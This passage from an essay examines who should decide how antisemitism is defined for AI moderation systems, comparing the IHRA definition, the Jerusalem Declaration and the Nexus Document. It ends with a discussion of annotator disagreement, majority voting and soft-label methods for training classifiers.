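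In Australia, Scott Morrison's government embraced the IHRA definition in 2021. In December 2025, gunmen murdered fifteen people at a Chanukah celebration at Bondi Beach, and in the days that followed the Australian government formally adopted an earlier plan by Segal, the Special Envoy to Combat Antisemitism. Her *Combatting Antisemitism* (2026), published in October, calls the IHRA definition the country's official one and, according to the National Secular Lobby, gives priority to embedding it across government, schools and universities. The Jewish Council of Australia's *Jewish Council slams Special Envoy’s ‘Trumpian’ roadmap for antisemitism* (2026) opposes this as a threat to political speech, and argues that it could be used against Jews who criticise Israel. A royal commission on antisemitism is due to report on 18 December 2026.

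However, the government of New South Wales decided in August 2026 not to appeal a Supreme Court judgment that rejected the IHRA definition, according to *Appeal abandoned. Rejection of IHRA antisemitism definition to stand* (Wingerei, 2026). A user in Sydney who asks which definition applies in Australia therefore needs a more careful answer than the envoy's phrase "official definition" suggests.

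Britain adopted the definition in December 2016, and the Antisemitism Policy Trust says that more than 250 local authorities followed. In Britain, too, some institutions want to undo adoption. The doctors' union voted in June 2026 in favour of scrapping the definition across the health service, as The Algemeiner's *British Doctors’ Union Votes to Scrap IHRA Antisemitism Definition* (2026) reported. The University of Edinburgh's Senate recommended that the university's Executive rescind it, which is a weaker step than the headline of The Jerusalem Post's *University of Edinburgh's Senate votes to rescind IHRA antisemitism definition* suggests. Neither vote withdrew the definition, because the union doesn't run the health service and the Senate left the decision to the Executive.

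A dispute over the definition can also block measures that both sides might otherwise support. At the European Youth Forum in November 2026, delegates tried to separate adoption of the IHRA definition from the rest of a motion on antisemitism. The European Union of Jewish Students then withdrew the whole motion (Cregor, 2026, *European Youth Forum rejects call for tougher action on antisemitism*).

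No state has adopted the Jerusalem Declaration, according to Dayan, and Kinzel and Poensgen found in 2024 that the most influential public bodies and civil groups in the field did not use it as a reference. This is some evidence that practitioners prefer the IHRA definition, but adoption counts are not a fair comparison, because the Jerusalem Declaration and the Nexus Document ask governments not to enact them as law. Even a legislature that agreed with them would therefore have a reason not to enact either one.

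## Who has the authority to set the definition

Even if many institutions have adopted a definition of antisemitism, they may not have had the right to choose it for other people. A developer who has to write one rule for everybody may still want to defer to someone. The obvious candidates are Jews, scholars, the state, the general public, and the company or customer that deploys the system.

Authority can mean expertise or the power to make a binding decision. A doctor is an authority on measles because she knows about it, so her opinion is good evidence that a rash is measles. A football referee has authority because the players need a ruling, and the ruling stands even if a replay shows it was wrong. Knowing a great deal about antisemitism does not give someone the power to decide how it is defined, and the body that has to decide may know very little about it.

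### The targeted group

The argument for letting Jews decide goes roughly as follows:

1. People who live with a prejudice recognise forms of it that others miss.
2. Outsiders have a motive to draw the boundary narrowly, because they are the ones who might stand accused.
3. The group has a shared view of the boundary, which others can find out.
4. So others should accept the group's view.

Experience teaches people to recognise prejudice. In 2016 antisemites on Twitter were putting triple brackets around Jewish names, and a Jewish journalist who had received fifty such messages knew what the brackets meant well before most moderators did. Experience also teaches people what tends to accompany a sentence, even one that everybody already understands, such as the sentence calling Israel's existence a racist endeavor. A student who heard it chanted outside a synagogue, and then heard what the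 crowd shouted at the people leaving, has evidence that most readers lack. Other people can weigh that evidence alongside the experience of a student who has only met the sentence in seminars.

It is also reasonable to suspect outsiders' motives, since politicians and editors have often excused antisemitism in their allies. But members of the group can have motives too. For example, a Jewish supporter of Israel's government may welcome a definition that shields that government from criticism. Some outsiders also have far more at stake than avoiding an accusation of antisemitism. The Institute of Race Relations' *Macpherson definition misunderstood in Labour Party anti-Semitism definition* cites the concern of Palestinians in Britain that a definition will suppress information about their history and lives, and adds that other people have a right to hear it.

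This dispute reached English schools in November 2026. Jaffa (2026), in *Major review of antisemitism in education faces legal challenge over IHRA recommendation*, reported that a review by Sir David Bell had urged schools to adopt the IHRA definition and that the government had accepted the recommendation. Good Law Project, the campaign group behind the challenge, asks in *Labour is censoring Israel’s critics* (2026) whether pupils whose relatives died in Gaza will still be able to call Israel a racist state. It argues that the policy conflicts with schools' duties to protect free expression and to present political issues in a balanced way. This overstates what the definition does, because the text leaves room for context and the government has said only that it will "encourage" its use, but a cautious teacher may well stop such a pupil anyway.

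Palestinians could also use the argument from experience. In 2022 the Arab Canadian Lawyers Association published a definition of anti-Palestinian racism that covers defaming Palestinians and their allies as inherently antisemitic. Jews and Palestinians can both be good witnesses to the prejudice they suffer, but if each group had the final say on what counts as prejudice against it, a moderator might have to delete a post as antisemitic and then discipline whoever had called it antisemitic.

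### The Macpherson principle

In Britain, people who think the targeted group should decide often cite the "Macpherson principle". In 1993 a gang of white youths murdered Stephen Lawrence, a black eighteen-year-old, in south-east London, and the police mishandled the case. Sir William Macpherson's 1999 report on the case recommended that an incident should count as racist whenever the victim, or anybody else, perceives it that way. Some people have taken this to mean that the victim decides what racism is.

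The report's next recommendation was that the police should record and investigate such incidents with equal commitment whether or not they were crimes. The Home Office study *Racist incidents* explains that the definition was meant not to depend on a police officer's interpretation, and that public bodies adopted it "for recording purposes". If a shopkeeper says that racists broke his window, an officer who doubts it must still record a racist incident. But to convict someone of a racially aggravated offence, prosecutors must prove the racial hostility in court, and the shopkeeper's belief is not enough.

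Opponents of the principle also misread it. Spiked's *How Macpherson wrote identity politics into law* (2019) presents the definition as a change in the law, although it was meant for recording incidents. The Institute of Race Relations, an anti-racist body, wants to keep the original meaning, in which the victim's perception starts an investigation but does not determine its result. It points out that the law rarely allows a presumption that nobody can rebut.

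Even the Community Security Trust, the main Jewish body that counts antisemitic incidents in Britain, requires more than someone's perception that an incident was antisemitic. It told the UK Parliament that it records an incident only if there is evidence of antisemitic motivation, targeting or content, and that it leaves out around a third of the potential incidents it receives. It had recorded around 1,400 incidents in the previous year, so at that rate it would have left out about 700.

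An online platform could apply Macpherson's distinction by logging every complaint made through its "report antisemitism" button under that heading and having a reviewer look at each one before anything is deleted. If the platform automatically deleted posts that drew enough complaints, people could organise complaints to remove an opponent's posts.

The principle's role in policing is now shrinking. In *Responding to hate*, the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, still traces its definitions of hate incidents to the Lawrence inquiry. But the UK government has announced that it will scrap "non-crime hate incidents", police records of reported hostility that breaks no law. The College's *Major reforms for police hate incident recording* (2026) proposes a replacement that makes clear that lawful speech is not a police matter. According to Full Fact's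 *Gov Tracker* (2026), the old guidance was still in force in August, and ministers aimed to introduce a new standard by early 2027.

### How far Jews agree

The remaining premise was that the group has a shared view. In 2012 the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights surveyed 5,847 Jews in eight European countries. About a third said they would consider a non-Jew antisemitic for criticising Israel, and around seven in ten said the same of one who supported boycotting Israel or Israelis.

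American surveys show a similar pattern. In AJC's 2019 survey, 84 per cent of American Jews called the statement "Israel has no right to exist" antisemitic. They were much more divided on the movement to boycott Israel. Thirty-five per cent thought it mostly antisemitic, and 47 per cent thought only that it had some antisemitic supporters. A 2021 poll for the Jewish Electorate Institute, a group led by Jewish Democrats, found that a quarter of Jewish voters agreed that Israel is an apartheid state. Nine per cent of all Jewish voters, and 20 per cent of those under 40, agreed that Israel has no right to exist.

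Researchers at City University London found in 2015 that 90 per cent of British Jews supported Israel's right to exist as a Jewish state, but only 59 per cent called themselves Zionists. A filter that treated "I'm not a Zionist" as a rejection of Israel would misclassify the views of many of the people it was meant to protect. All four surveys predate the October 2023 attacks and the war in Gaza, and opinion may have changed since.

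If a majority of Jews set the definition, denying Israel's right to exist would count as antisemitic and ordinary criticism of Israel would not. Whether boycotts counted would depend on the country and the question asked. But some Jews would disagree with the majority. A Jewish student who opposes Zionism might ask a chatbot about her views and be told that they are antisemitic because Jews say so. She could be wrong, since Jews can hold antisemitic beliefs, but the chatbot would need a better argument than the size of the majority.

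Jewish organisations disagree about how to define antisemitism, so deferring to them doesn't settle the question. In Australia, the Executive Council of Australian Jewry supports the IHRA definition and the Jewish Council of Australia campaigns against it. The Executive Council represents far more of organised Jewish life, but communal bodies usually draw their delegates from synagogues and societies, so Jews who don't belong to one have little say. When nearly all Jews agree that something is antisemitic, a developer has strong evidence and should need a very good reason to disagree. The evidence is weaker for boycotts of Israel, because Jews disagree about whether they are antisemitic.

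### Scholars

Scholars might seem a way round the politics, and the Jerusalem Declaration draws on their standing. Their claim has three premises:

1. Scholars know the history and recurring forms of antisemitism better than other people.
2. Scholarly criticism corrects for personal bias.
3. Knowledge of this kind can settle where the boundary lies.

Scholars disagree about the definition, which is an easy objection to the claim that they know best. Many signed the declaration, while others, including Nelson and Dayan, reject it. But they share a great deal of knowledge. Historians on both sides can explain that people accused Jews of disloyalty long before Israel existed, as in the Dreyfus affair in France, which is a good reason to be suspicious of the same accusation today.

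It is harder to trust that criticism has corrected the bias. A list of signatures shows who agrees with a text, and scholars may sign for the same political reasons as anyone else. But scholars usually publish their evidence with their arguments, so an outsider can check a claim about how a slogan has been used without trusting the person who makes it.

The claim fails on the last premise. Suppose researchers found that 70 per cent of people who call Israel's existence racist also believe classic myths about Jewish power. This important finding would settle that factual dispute between the camps. But someone would still have to decide whether to apply the label to a sentence when 30 per cent of those who say it don't believe the myths. That decision depends on how bad it is to accuse an innocent speaker compared with letting a hostile one pass, and historians have no special knowledge of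 that. Research also can't establish whether denying Jews a state would wrong them even if nobody hated them. Philosophers can show that someone's views on the question are inconsistent, but people can usually repair an inconsistency in more than one way.

### The state and its law

A government can claim authority in the referee's sense, whatever it knows:

1. An elected government acts for everybody, including the targeted group and the people whose speech a definition restricts.
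2. The law gives people a way to challenge a bad definition and correct it.
3. An AI system should obey the law of the country where it operates.
4. So the system should use the state's definition.

Ministers have often adopted definitions without a vote in the legislature, as Britain's did with the IHRA definition in 2016, and this weakens the democratic case for using government definitions. Voters can still remove ministers but not the staff of an AI company, which is some reason to prefer a government's definition. But winning an election doesn't make a government impartial. Governments have alliances and enemies in the Middle East, and any of them may find it useful to broaden or narrow the definition of antisemitism.

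Some governments define harms mainly to protect themselves. Since 2022 Russia has punished people for "discrediting" its armed forces, and in 2023 its Supreme Court declared the "international LGBT movement" extremist. A model that used the local legal definition of extremism would have to tell users in Russia that a gay rights group is extremist. A developer who rejects Russia's definition but follows a democracy's definition of antisemitism is judging which governments to trust, and on which questions.

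The New South Wales judgment against the IHRA definition of antisemitism shows how the law can correct a definition and why a state may not have a single one. The state's government had asked the Supreme Court to restrict the liberty of Mohommed Farhat, who had been jailed for setting fire to a car and spraying anti-Israel slogans in a Sydney suburb. Prosecutors put forward the IHRA definition. Justice Desmond Fagan refused the order and rejected the definition, though both Australia and New South Wales had officially adopted it (Pollock, 2026, *Australian judge rejects IHRA defintion of antisemitism in anti-Israel graffiti case*). He also disputed that the state's policy included the IHRA definition's examples. The state's attorney general later told parliament that an appeal would have "no prospect of success", according to Wingerei.

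The Executive Council of Australian Jewry called for a judicial review. Its co-chair, Alex Ryvchin, said that choosing a Jewish neighbourhood made the crime antisemitic, whereas Fagan accepted that Farhat had not known the area was Jewish, so their disagreement is partly about facts. Fagan also stated in the judgment that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza, which is unlikely to persuade the definition's supporters that the court was neutral.

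In Britain, too, a public body's ruling is hard to reconcile with a common reading of the government's preferred definition of antisemitism, the IHRA definition. An employment tribunal ruled that a Bristol professor's anti-Zionist beliefs had legal protection, though not blanket protection, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UK tribunal rules professor’s anti-Zionist beliefs are legally protected*. The ruling doesn't strictly contradict the definition, which never uses the word "Zionism", but a chatbot that told a British employer that anti-Zionism is antisemitic "under official policy" could lead the employer to dismiss someone unlawfully.

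A system can obey the law without adopting a state's definitions. Germany makes Holocaust denial a crime, and a platform there must remove it. A non-binding definition, which guides how officials interpret a term, creates no such duty. The state therefore has a good claim to decide what is unlawful on its territory, but not what a model should tell a user in Rome about a speech in Sydney.

### The general public

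Fagan's reasons for rejecting the IHRA text appealed to a different authority. He called its core "so verbose and imprecise" that nobody could realistically attribute it to an ordinary, reasonably informed Australian. In his view the word already had an established meaning, "prejudice against or hostility towards Jews as Jews", which the definition was trying to change. The general argument is this:

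1. A word means what competent speakers use it to mean.
2. A rule that binds everyone should use words in a sense that everyone can foresee.
3. We can find out what the ordinary sense is and apply it.
4. So the ordinary sense of "antisemitic" should govern.

Ordinary usage fixes what a word means at a given time, but people sometimes have good reason to change it. Until 1991, English law did not treat a man who forced his wife to have sex as a rapist, and many people used the word that way. Campaigners wanted the word to cover such men, and few people now think they were wrong. Supporters of the IHRA definition of antisemitism can say that they are doing the same for Jews. Changing a word's meaning is not wrong in itself, but the campaigners on marital rape had to persuade people before they could claim that ordinary usage supported them.

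The demand for foreseeable rules is strong when a court may restrict someone's liberty. It is weaker when a chatbot explains a debate, because a user can learn about an unfamiliar definition without being penalised under it. Foreseeability is also not a reason to prefer ordinary usage to a published rule, since a platform can give its users fair notice by posting a detailed definition.

The ordinary sense is also too general to settle disputed cases. Both camps can accept "hostility towards Jews as Jews" and still disagree about whether opposing a Jewish state counts as that. A survey could measure how many Australians think it does, but fewer than one in a hundred Australians are Jewish, and most of the rest have never had to recognise antisemitism for their own safety. Public usage is a good guide to how people will understand a chatbot that says "antisemitic" without explanation, but it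 does not show that the public has drawn the boundary in the right place.

### The company or its customer

Until somebody else settles the matter, whoever runs the system will decide in practice. The argument that this is legitimate has three premises:

1. A system that acts on a harm needs some rule, and whoever runs it has to choose one.
2. Whoever runs it answers for the results.
3. People who dislike the rule can use a different service.

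A company has to choose some definition, so critics can't reasonably demand that it have none. But the company isn't entitled to choose whatever it likes, and critics can ask it to give its reasons, publish the definition and change it when the reasons turn out to be bad.

Companies answer mainly to shareholders, paying customers and regulators, and a Palestinian or Jewish user whose post the company removes may be none of these. An appeals process makes the company answerable to that user too, if someone who can reverse the decision reads the appeal. Users can switch when there are many similar services, but a pupil can't change the chatbot her school bought, and people who leave a large platform may lose their audience.

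These weaknesses matter less for a customer with a narrow purpose. A charity that guards synagogues could tell its model to log incidents under the IHRA definition, and a debating society could use the Jerusalem Declaration to decide which motions to allow. Everyone involved could know which definition applied and why. A company has a much weaker claim to choose the default definition for millions of people, most of whom never learn that there is one.

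### A consistency test

One way to check whether people believe in the authority they cite is to see whether they accept it for a different harm. The UK government's *A Definition of Anti-Muslim Hostility*, published on 9 March 2026, supplies a good comparison, not least because it cites the IHRA definition as a precedent. It covers three things:

- intentionally committing, assisting or encouraging crimes against people because they are Muslim or seem to be;
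- prejudicial stereotyping of Muslims as a group with fixed negative characteristics, "with the intention of encouraging hatred against them";
- unlawful discrimination that is meant to disadvantage Muslims.

The text is non-statutory, so it does not change the law. It also lists protected speech, including criticizing Islam and "ridiculing or insulting" it.

A working group under Dominic Grieve, a former Conservative attorney general, had privately advised the government on its definition of anti-Muslim hostility. *‘Anti-Muslim hostility’ definition falls short, say senior Muslim figures* (Javed, 2026) reports that one member, Shaista Gohir, was pleased with the definition and said ministers had kept most of the group's wording. The Muslim Council of Britain, an umbrella body, declined to endorse it, and its secretary general called it a "diminished version". The Islamophobia Response Unit,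 a charity that helps victims, also declined. Its chief executive, Majid Iqbal, argued that requiring intent sets a "very high threshold", and gave the example of recruitment that excludes people with Muslim names through unconscious bias.

Much of the argument was about the name. In 2018 a cross-party group of MPs and peers defined Islamophobia as a kind of racism aimed at "expressions of Muslimness or perceived Muslimness". Labour endorsed this definition in opposition, but in government it adopted a definition of "anti-Muslim hostility" instead. MEND's *Government’s Anti-Muslim Hostility Definition Must Lead to Real Change* (2026), a statement by a Muslim campaign group, calls the new text watered down and prefers "Islamophobia" for capturing how discrimination works through institutions. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, the sociologist Nasar Meer (2026) considered official recognition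 better than silence but found the text weakest on structural racism. Humanists UK (2026) welcomed the balance between protecting Muslims and allowing criticism of Islam, while Evangelical Times' *Government publishes controversial ‘Islamophobia’ definition, to the dismay of free speech supporters* (2026) reported fears that the definition would hinder such criticism.

Take-up has been slow. Jeraj (2026), in *No anti-Muslim hostility tsar six months after government pledge*, reported that among the ten hospital trusts and ten councils whose areas have the highest proportions of Muslims, three trusts and only one council had adopted the definition. Two other councils used different definitions of Islamophobia. The planned "special representative" to oversee the definition did not yet exist. Shehadi (2026), in *UK leader Burnham promises to fight anti-Muslim hatred after 'decade of division'*,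 reported that the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised an adviser on anti-Muslim hatred in late October.

The table shows what four possible rules would imply for each harm in Britain.

| Rule | Antisemitism | Hostility to Muslims |
|---|---|---|
| The group's main organisations choose | The IHRA definition | Probably a definition of "Islamophobia" as racism |
| The government chooses | The IHRA definition | The March 2026 definition |
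| Stereotyping counts only if the speaker intends to encourage hatred | Would exclude a sincere believer in a Jewish banking conspiracy who wishes nobody harm | Already part of the government's definition |
| The text must list protected speech | The Jerusalem Declaration and Nexus Document do; the IHRA text has one general sentence | The government's definition does |

Someone who supports the IHRA definition of antisemitism because Jewish organisations chose it, but rejects the definition of Islamophobia that Muslim organisations prefer as a threat to free speech, has not accepted that the targeted group decides. The same goes for someone who defers to the Muslim Council on Islamophobia but tells mainstream Jewish bodies that they are wrong about antisemitism. It also goes for the British government if it adopted the IHRA text because most Jewish organisations wanted it.

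The Muslim and Jewish cases may differ in relevant ways. Islam is a religion and Israel is a state, but people must be free to reject any religion and criticise any state, which supports explicit protection for speech in both definitions. Muslim organisations are divided, and some people question their standing. In September 2026 the Muslim Council responded to claims by the Free Speech Union and others that it was "extremist" (Begum (2026), in *MCB Response To Bad Faith Actor Claims*). Jewish organisations are also divided, though less evenly. The history of the Holocaust is a better reason to treat the cases differently, because it suggests that mistakes about antisemitism can do unusually great harm. That history is relevant to how much danger to tolerate, but it doesn't give any organisation the right to decide the definition.

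The rule about intent is the hardest to accept for both harms. Few people would say that a man who sincerely believes in a Jewish banking conspiracy is not antisemitic just because he doesn't want anyone to hate Jews. The government could answer that "hostility" refers to conduct, as its guidance explains, while "antisemitism" also refers to a belief. That would remove the inconsistency, but it would leave Britain without an official word for similar beliefs about Muslims. Amina Easat-Daas, a politics lecturer whom Javed quotes, warns of a "hierarchy of racism" for a related reason.

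Developers can run the same test with paired sentences. Pakistan was founded in 1947 as a homeland for the Muslims of British India, so a developer might compare "The existence of Pakistan is a racist endeavor" with the sentence about Israel. The Pakistan sentence does not meet the British definition on its face, because it neither stereotypes Muslims nor encourages a crime. A defender of the IHRA example could reply that Israel is the only Jewish state while Muslims have many, and that there is no comparable movement to abolish Pakistan. These differences are real, and a developer who relies on them should state them in the rule so that people can dispute them.

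### Whether a fair procedure can replace an authority

Perhaps no one needs the authority to settle the boundary if people reach the rule fairly. The philosopher John Rawls developed the main version of this idea in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He argued that free people will go on disagreeing about values even when they reason well, because the evidence is complex and they weigh it differently. When they use political power over one another on fundamental questions, they should therefore offer reasons that others could reasonably accept as free and equal citizens, which Rawls called public reason. For example, "Posts like this lead to attacks on Jews" is a public reason for deleting a post if there is evidence for it, but "Scripture promised the land to the Jews" is not, because people of other faiths have no reason to accept it.

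Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, applied a similar idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He argued that the task is to find principles that people with different values could endorse as fair, not to find the true moral theory and build it into machines. People disagree about morality, so a developer who built in one theory would be imposing it on everyone else. Gabriel considered three ways to find such principles: looking for ones that different outlooks already share, asking what people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society, and combining people's actual views, for example by voting.

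Looking for agreement among the three definitions of antisemitism identifies the core cases. All three condemn the myth that Jews control the banks, so a developer can treat that myth as antisemitic without choosing a definition. This approach doesn't help with the racist-endeavor sentence, because the definitions disagree about it.

Rawls called the second method the veil of ignorance. You choose a rule for a university's chatbot without knowing whether you will be a Jewish student who faces abuse on campus or a Palestinian student whose grandparents lost their home in 1948. You would probably want firm action on core cases and on harassment, however it is worded. You would also want the university to be slow to punish disputed opinions, since you might be the person it punished. But the method can't settle factual disputes about what speech causes, so if you believed that the racist-endeavor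 sentence often leads to violence, you might accept the risk of being punished and ban it.

Voting always yields an answer, but a small minority may lose every time unless the rules protect it. Public reason often supports more than one answer. One side can say that denying Jews a state denies them something other peoples have, and the other that banning that position would stop Palestinians from describing their own history. Both are reasons that someone outside the conflict could accept. Rawls recognised that this can happen, and thought that citizens should then vote for the answer they sincerely found most reasonable.

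It is also unclear whether public reason should apply to a company's chatbot. Rawls meant it for constitutional essentials and basic justice, and chiefly for judges, officials and candidates. He did not ask churches or universities to conduct all their discussions by it, and a chatbot may seem closer to a university than to a court. The best reply is that Rawls required public reason because of the power exercised over people who disagree, and a company that decides what millions of people may post has some of that power. This reply is stronger for deleting posts than for answering questions, since a user can argue with an answer.

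Fair procedure rules out "we are the government" and "we own the servers" as sufficient reasons for a definition. It also requires the people who choose a definition to publish it, explain it in terms that the losing side could accept, and hear challenges. But someone still has to decide who takes part, which options they consider, and which views are too unreasonable to count, and each camp will be tempted to dismiss the other's view as unreasonable. Even a procedure that was fair in both Britain and Jordan could produce different rules in the two countries, and a company serving both with one model would have to pick one country's rules or let the answer depend on where the user lives.

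## What annotator disagreement shows and how to model it

Before a developer can train or test a classifier for antisemitism, annotators usually have to apply the chosen definition to thousands of posts, and they often disagree. HateXplain is a dataset of 20,148 social media posts, each labelled by three paid online workers as hate speech, offensive or normal. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) found that the three workers disagreed about 48.7 per cent of the training posts. When a category is contested, some disagreement will come from the political dispute over its definition and some from labelling mistakes.

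### From votes to a label

In most projects, researchers collect posts, write instructions and send each post to a few annotators, often three to five. They then take a majority vote on each post and train the classifier on the winning labels as if they were facts.

Majority voting discards the size of the majority, so a post that two of three annotators call hateful gets the same label as one that all three do. It can also make consistent annotators look inconsistent. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) describes two sentences that contain the same phrase but go to different groups of annotators. If most people in one group find the phrase offensive and most in the other don't, one sentence is labeled hate speech and the other harmless, even if every annotator judges the phrase the same way each time.

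Majority voting also hides who was in the minority. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett et al., 2024) reports that majority labels agree disproportionately with white annotators, because the vote favours whichever group is largest. It adds that researchers confuse two senses of "biased". An annotator whose answers are far from the average is biased in the statistical sense, but may be the only one who understands the post. In 2016, most annotators would have seen the triple brackets around Jewish names as just odd punctuation, and the few who recognised them as an antisemitic marker would have been outvoted.

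### Asking for a view or teaching a rule

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* that researchers should choose in advance between two approaches. The descriptive approach asks annotators for their own views and treats the answers as a survey, which is what a sociologist studying how the British use the word "antisemitic" needs. The prescriptive approach trains annotators to apply one written rule, whatever they think of it. A platform whose policy adopts the Jerusalem Declaration needs this approach. Many datasets follow neither, because their instructions are loose enough for annotators to follow their own opinions, but the researchers then treat the majority label as the correct one.

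Röttger and colleagues tested how instructions affect agreement by randomly dividing 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and giving every group the same 200 tweets. The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second received detailed guidelines and judged whether each tweet met the criteria for hate speech. The third answered the second group's question with only a short definition. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.20 for the first group, 0.78 for the second and 0.15 for the third. For comparison, *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) gives the HateXplain dataset's agreement as 0.46.

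The third group's result is the most useful for anyone writing instructions. A short definition produced no more agreement than asking people how they felt, so giving annotators the IHRA definition's core sentence without its examples would probably not make them consistent. Detailed rules might also produce less agreement on posts about Israel than they did on general hate speech, because annotators are more likely to start with firm opinions. High agreement shows only that people apply a rule in the same way. If one team reached 0.78 with the IHRA definition and another did so with the Jerusalem Declaration, they would still give the racist-endeavor sentence opposite labels.

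Both approaches are hard to carry out. A survey needs dozens or hundreds of people to rate each post to be representative. Röttger and colleagues mention a study that recruited 641 annotators but could have them rate only 15 examples. A survey also has no correct answers, so a researcher can't easily tell an unusual opinion from a mistake. Teaching a rule requires someone to write guidelines for unforeseen cases, and annotators fill the gaps with their own views.

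*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guideline they applied to each post. It found only one earlier project that required this, a 2023 dataset on antisemitism. These records would be especially useful for a contested category. If annotators note that a post matches the IHRA example on self-determination, a researcher who prefers another definition can find those posts and reconsider them without rereading the whole dataset. The records wouldn't help with posts that only the other definition covers, such as a demand that Jewish students condemn Israel, because the annotators would have no guideline to record.

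### Telling the causes apart

*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, groups the sources of disagreement into the data, the task and the annotators. Researchers can test for each source, though the tests are imperfect.

Careless annotators are the easiest to find. Fleisig and colleagues recommend mixing in control items on which no reasonable person would disagree. For antisemitism, the core cases can serve as control items. Someone who marks "Jews control the banks" as harmless either hasn't read it or rejects what every serious definition says, and shouldn't be labelling posts under any of those definitions in either case. Marking a call to boycott Israel as harmless isn't evidence of either problem, so a researcher who uses disputed cases as control items will dismiss people for the side they take in the dispute.

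If the text is unclear, more context should reduce the disagreement. Annotators who split over "They own all the media now" may agree once they see the news story it appeared under. The wording of the task can also matter. Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment where people were less likely to say that an outfit broke a dress code than to say that it had the features the code banned. Annotators may likewise be less willing to call a post antisemitic than to say that it denies Jews a state, even under a definition that equates the two, because they are thinking about what will happen to the author.

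Disagreement that comes from experience is hard to separate from disagreement that comes from opinion. Davani and colleagues cite a study of gang-related tweets in which people from the communities concerned drew on their own lives and labeled the tweets differently from graduate students. One test is to tell the other annotators what the experienced ones know. If they change their answers after learning that triple brackets around a name are an antisemitic way to mark someone as Jewish, they lacked knowledge. If two attentive annotators know the same facts and agree on what the post means but still disagree about the label, they probably hold different definitions or draw the line in different places.

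Muhumuza and colleagues looked for that last kind of disagreement in HateXplain. Of the 950 test posts on which annotators disagreed, 405 (42.6 per cent) had only "hate speech" and "offensive" labels, so the annotators all thought the post was bad but differed over how bad. They had also highlighted the words that justified their labels, which let the researchers check for carelessness. For each pair of annotators, the researchers divided the number of words both had highlighted by the number that either had. Among pairs who chose different labels for these posts, 58.2 per cent scored above 0.5, and some had highlighted exactly the same words.

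This is decent evidence that the annotators had read the posts. It is weaker evidence that they had considered, stable views about where hatred begins, since two people will both highlight the one slur in a short post even if one of them then picks a label at random. Muhumuza and colleagues accept that they can't rule out noise with three annotators per post. "Offensive" is also the middle of three options, so even random one-step errors would cause more disagreement there than at either end.

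Agreement can also be misleading. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2026) had 18 people label ambiguous videos with and without a model's suggestions. With the suggestions, annotators took 23 per cent less time on average and agreed more. The variety of labels hardly changed, so the extra agreement was mostly about when events began and ended. The researchers do not rule out that the suggestions also influenced the labels in subtler ways. If a model suggested "antisemitic" or "not antisemitic" to every annotator, a rise in agreement might only show that they had deferred to it.

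### How much of the disagreement is over the definition

With enough annotators, one can calculate how much of the disagreement comes from the definition. Suppose 100 people label the racist-endeavor sentence. 50 follow a broad definition, and 45 of them (90 per cent) call it antisemitic. The other 50 follow a narrow definition, and 10 of them (20 per cent) call it antisemitic. Overall, 55 per cent call it antisemitic.

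Statisticians measure the spread of yes-or-no answers by their variance, which is *p*(1 − *p*) when a share *p* of people say yes. It is 0 when everybody agrees and 0.25 when they split evenly. The total splits into two parts:

- The total variance is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475.
- Within the broad group the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and within the narrow group it is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The average is 0.125.
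- Each group's rate is 0.35 away from the overall rate of 0.55, so the variance between the groups is 0.35² = 0.1225.

The last two figures add up to the total, and about half of the disagreement (0.1225 out of 0.2475) is between people who follow different definitions. This share is due to the definitions only if the groups are otherwise alike, which a researcher can ensure by assigning the definitions at random. If annotators chose their own, the gap would also reflect other differences between the people who prefer each definition.

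Better training can reduce only the disagreement within each group. If the sentence clearly meets the broad definition but not the narrow one, and everyone learns to apply their group's definition perfectly, all fifty people in the broad group will say yes and all fifty in the narrow group will say no. The total variance will rise slightly, to 0.25, and all of it will be between the groups. A project manager who saw only the total might conclude that the training had failed.

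The majority label also depends on whom the project happened to recruit:

| Annotators using the broad definition | Annotators using the narrow definition | Share who say "antisemitic" | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30 | 69% | Antisemitic |
| 50 | 50 | 55% | Antisemitic |
| 40 | 60 | 48% | Not antisemitic |
| 20 | 80 | 34% | Not antisemitic |

Swapping ten annotators between the second row and the third flips the label, although nobody has changed their mind. The label changes at 43 broad-definition annotators out of a hundred. Real projects seldom ask a hundred people, and smaller groups make the label less stable. If a project drew three annotators at random from the evenly split hundred, most of the three would say "antisemitic" about 58 per cent of the time. If two separate trios labelled the same sentence, their labels would differ about 49 per cent of the time, close to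 the 50 per cent expected from coin flips.

### Soft labels

The simplest remedy is to keep the share of annotators who chose each answer. A soft label records that 55 per cent of annotators called the sentence antisemitic, rather than just "antisemitic". Researchers have trained models on such labels since at least 2014. Training requires every annotator's answer for each post. The model predicts the share for each answer and receives a penalty that grows with the distance between its prediction and the real shares. For a new post, it estimates, for example, that 55 per cent of annotators would call it antisemitic.

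The estimate describes only the pool that supplied the labels, so it has the problem shown in the table. It is also coarse when few people label each post, because three annotators giving yes-or-no answers can produce only four possible shares. The same soft label can also result from different kinds of disagreement. If 55 per cent of the broad group and 55 per cent of the narrow group called "They own all the media now" antisemitic, its soft label would be identical to that of the racist-endeavor sentence, but none of the variance would lie between the groups. A moderator should look for context for the media sentence and check the platform's definition for the racist-endeavor sentence, but can't tell which to do from the soft label alone.

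### One prediction per annotator

Davani and colleagues modelled each annotator separately. They worked mainly with the Gab Hate Corpus, 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, each labelled by at least three of 18 annotators. In their best design, a shared language model turns a post into a list of numbers that represents its content. Eighteen small output layers then each predict how one annotator would label the post. Each layer learns from the posts its annotator labelled, while the shared model learns from all of them. A developer can take a vote among the 18 predictions or look at how much they differ.

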